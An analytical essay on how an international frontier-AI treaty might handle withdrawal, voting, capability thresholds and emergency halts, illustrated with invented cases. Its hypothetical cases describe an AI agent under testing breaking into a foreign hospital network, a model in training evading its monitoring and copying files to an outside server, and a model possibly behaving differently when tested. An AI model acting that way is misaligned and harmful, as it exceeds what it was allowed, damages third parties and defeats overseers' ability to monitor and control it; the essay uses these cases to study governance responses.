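| Treaty | Notice | Grounds | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | None needed | Japan, which ended it for everyone in 1936 |
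| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, in 2003; others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States, in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year, after the first 3 years | None needed | United States, in 2020 and 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |

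The departing government decides for itself whether events are extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia could dispute this decision but not prevent it. Finke therefore rates this kind of clause highly for protecting sovereignty but poorly as a sign that the danger has passed.

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members bound for much longer could fall behind an outsider that had just obtained enough chips. The period is shorter than in roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. It would also give the remaining members only four months to respond to a member's departure.

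The assets a departing state keeps probably matter more than the length of its notice period. Under Finke's terms, the state would keep all its data centres, so it could begin a huge training run the day after the notice expired. North Korea kept its reactor when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006 while other governments still disputed whether it had legally left.

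Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment during its 12-month notice period. It is hard to see who would make the United States or China do this. The draft relies on the threat of sabotage or force, which might be more dangerous than the withdrawal if the departing state is a nuclear power. They also mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. That would be safer than bombing, but a rival could refuse renewal to shut down another country's hospitals in an unrelated dispute.

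Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. But governments are less likely to join a treaty they cannot leave, and a member that feels trapped can stop complying. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, without formally withdrawing.

A more modest rule would stop governments from leaving to escape an investigation. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a country at war remains bound until the war ends. A frontier AI treaty could similarly delay a withdrawal until investigators had reported on any incident already before the body. Under general treaty law, a state also remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left.

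### Two versions of the same body

The following cases are invented. They compare two versions of a body that has no court and 30 member governments, including those of the countries where the main developers are based.

In the consensus version, any member can block a finding, an inspection or a warning, even when the decision concerns its own conduct. In the voting version, members first try to reach consensus and, if that fails, decide by two-thirds of the votes cast. Governments that are parties to a dispute cannot vote. An independent reviewer, chosen by lot from an agreed list, can read secret evidence and suspend a decision or send it back.

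If one government is excluded and the other 29 all vote, a decision needs 20 votes. If two are excluded, it needs 19 out of 28. Either way, ten opponents can block it.

### A break-in and a withheld report

An AI agent that a developer is testing breaks into a hospital network in another member state. The hospital's records show that the attack came from servers the developer had rented. The developer gives its own government a full report, which the government classifies.

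In the consensus version, the hospital's government complains and the secretariat asks for the report. The host government refuses, and also blocks a proposal to send investigators to the hospital. The council has only the hospital's records and makes no finding. The hospital's government can publish the records or ban the developer's products, and the hospital can sue in the developer's country, where the report may remain secret. The body cannot accuse the host at all, so it cannot do so wrongly, but nobody can appeal if its failure to act was a mistake.

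In the voting version, the treaty requires developers to keep their logs and governments to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The hospital's government can invite investigators without a vote, and they compare the hospital's records with those of the company that rented out the servers. The host government then has five days to explain itself, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. If it still withholds the report and members cannot agree on what to do, 19 of the 28 voting members can find that it broke its duty to report.

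Without the vote, the other 28 would reach consensus only about 5% of the time if each had an independent 10% chance of objecting. They would almost always reach a two-thirds majority, unless the host had ten loyal allies.

The host government can still withhold the report, and the finding could be wrong about the developer. For example, a criminal might have stolen the developer's password. The reviewer could read the report on the host government's premises and tell the council only whether it supported the finding. If it did not, the council would have to withdraw the finding publicly, and the developer could claim money for lost contracts from a compensation fund. This gives an innocent developer's government a good reason to show the reviewer the report.

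### A disputed threshold

Members have agreed that extra duties apply to any model that breaks into a standard test network in at least half of its attempts. A safety institute in one country reports that a foreign model succeeded in six attempts out of ten. The institute in the developer's country reports three successes in ten, and its government denies that the model has crossed the threshold.

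Both institutes may have run the test properly. If the model's true success rate is 45%, a team making ten attempts will see six or more successes about 26% of the time, and three or fewer about 27% of the time. Even 200 attempts would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

In the consensus version, the host government objects, so the extra duties do not apply. Other countries can still restrict the model in their own markets, as they did with the 737 MAX. The host's veto fully protects the developer from a false alarm, but everyone else has less protection from a model that really is dangerous. If the treaty instead assumed that a model was above the threshold until everyone agreed it was not, a rival could hold back a harmless model indefinitely.

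In the voting version, experts from neither country repeat the test 200 times and report to the council, which can adopt their finding with 19 of 28 votes. If they find a success rate of 46%, with a margin of error of seven points, the threshold lies within that margin and the treaty needs a rule for unclear results. It could require cheap precautions in such cases, such as better protection against theft of the model, and allow delays to a model's release only when the result is clearly above the threshold.

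The reviewer would check whether the experts had used the agreed test, listened to the developer and looked for signs that the model behaved differently when tested. If they had not, the duties would be suspended while another team repeated the work, and the developer could claim compensation for the delay. Other members should also be able to ask for a review, because the experts might wrongly clear a dangerous model.

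### An urgent halt

An employee tells the secretariat that a model in training has evaded its monitoring and copied files to an outside server. The employee sends part of a log as evidence. The director wants the developer to halt training that day. The host government replies that the files were harmless test data.

In the consensus version, the director can call the developer and the host government, but the host vetoes a formal request and a warning to other members. The veto prevents an expensive mistake if the host is right, but if it is wrong, the other members may learn of the danger only when their own systems are attacked, and they have no claim against the body.

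In the voting version, the director could order a 72-hour halt and warn every member's incident team at once. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a partial model, in which the director-general can immediately change the limits on training for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. Members would have those 72 hours to reach consensus or vote. With 20 of 29 votes, they could extend the halt to ten days, after which it would lapse unless the reviewer had seen the full log and confirmed the danger.

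A developer can save its progress and resume training later, so a mistaken halt mainly causes delay. If renting each chip costs $3 an hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $7.2 million a day, or $72 million for ten days. A compensation fund limited to $50 million per case would cover about a week of rent. It would not compensate the developer for falling behind its competitors.

The order would legally bind the host government. If that government and the developer both ignored it, other members could cut off chip supplies or ban the model from their markets. Those penalties would take months to have much effect, whereas an escaped model could do damage within hours. In this case, the main practical advantage of the voting version is that it gives other countries early warning.

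The case also depends on an employee being willing to talk. The draft by Scher and his co-authors would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that prevented the employee from doing so, ban retaliation, and require members to offer the employee and their family asylum or similar protection.

### What the voting version costs

The voting version would require host governments to give up much more than either the United States or China has offered, so both might stay out.

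The voting version could still be the better choice if host governments rarely let the consensus version act. As a rough calculation, suppose the consensus version covers 95% of frontier training, but host governments let it act in only one in ten serious cases. It then acts in 9.5% of all serious cases. If the voting version acts in 80% of the serious cases among its own members, it acts in more cases overall as long as it covers more than 12% of frontier training. If host governments instead let the consensus version act in half of serious cases, the voting version would have to cover about 59%, which it could hardly do without the United States.

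The choice therefore depends heavily on how often host governments would cooperate without being outvoted, and nobody has good evidence on that. The calculation also leaves out the information members share. A government that never joins may not warn the others about accidents, even when it would have done so willingly as a member with a veto.

A compromise would use voting to establish and publish facts, as in the first two cases, but leave the decision to halt training with the host government, which would have to answer the director's request in writing within 24 hours. The government would lose some control over what others learned about an accident but keep control over its developers. Even the United States and China might accept this, because each could also be the victim. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital, the United States would want investigators to have access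 to the evidence.

### What members could agree in advance

Governments could settle much of this before anyone knows who will be accused. They could agree on how many times to repeat a test, which logs developers must keep, and how quickly governments must report an incident. They could also let any victim invite investigators, set an expiry date for emergency measures, and pay into a compensation fund. None of these rules obviously favours one country over another.

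The level of a capability threshold and the power to order a halt would be harder to agree on, because they would mostly affect American and Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path in which limits on training come only in the third stage. The first stage includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In the second, the American and Chinese governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other of large training runs. The two governments have already announced a channel for AI incidents.

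The list of reviewers should be among the first things members agree on, because once there is a case to decide, each side will object to anyone who might rule against it.
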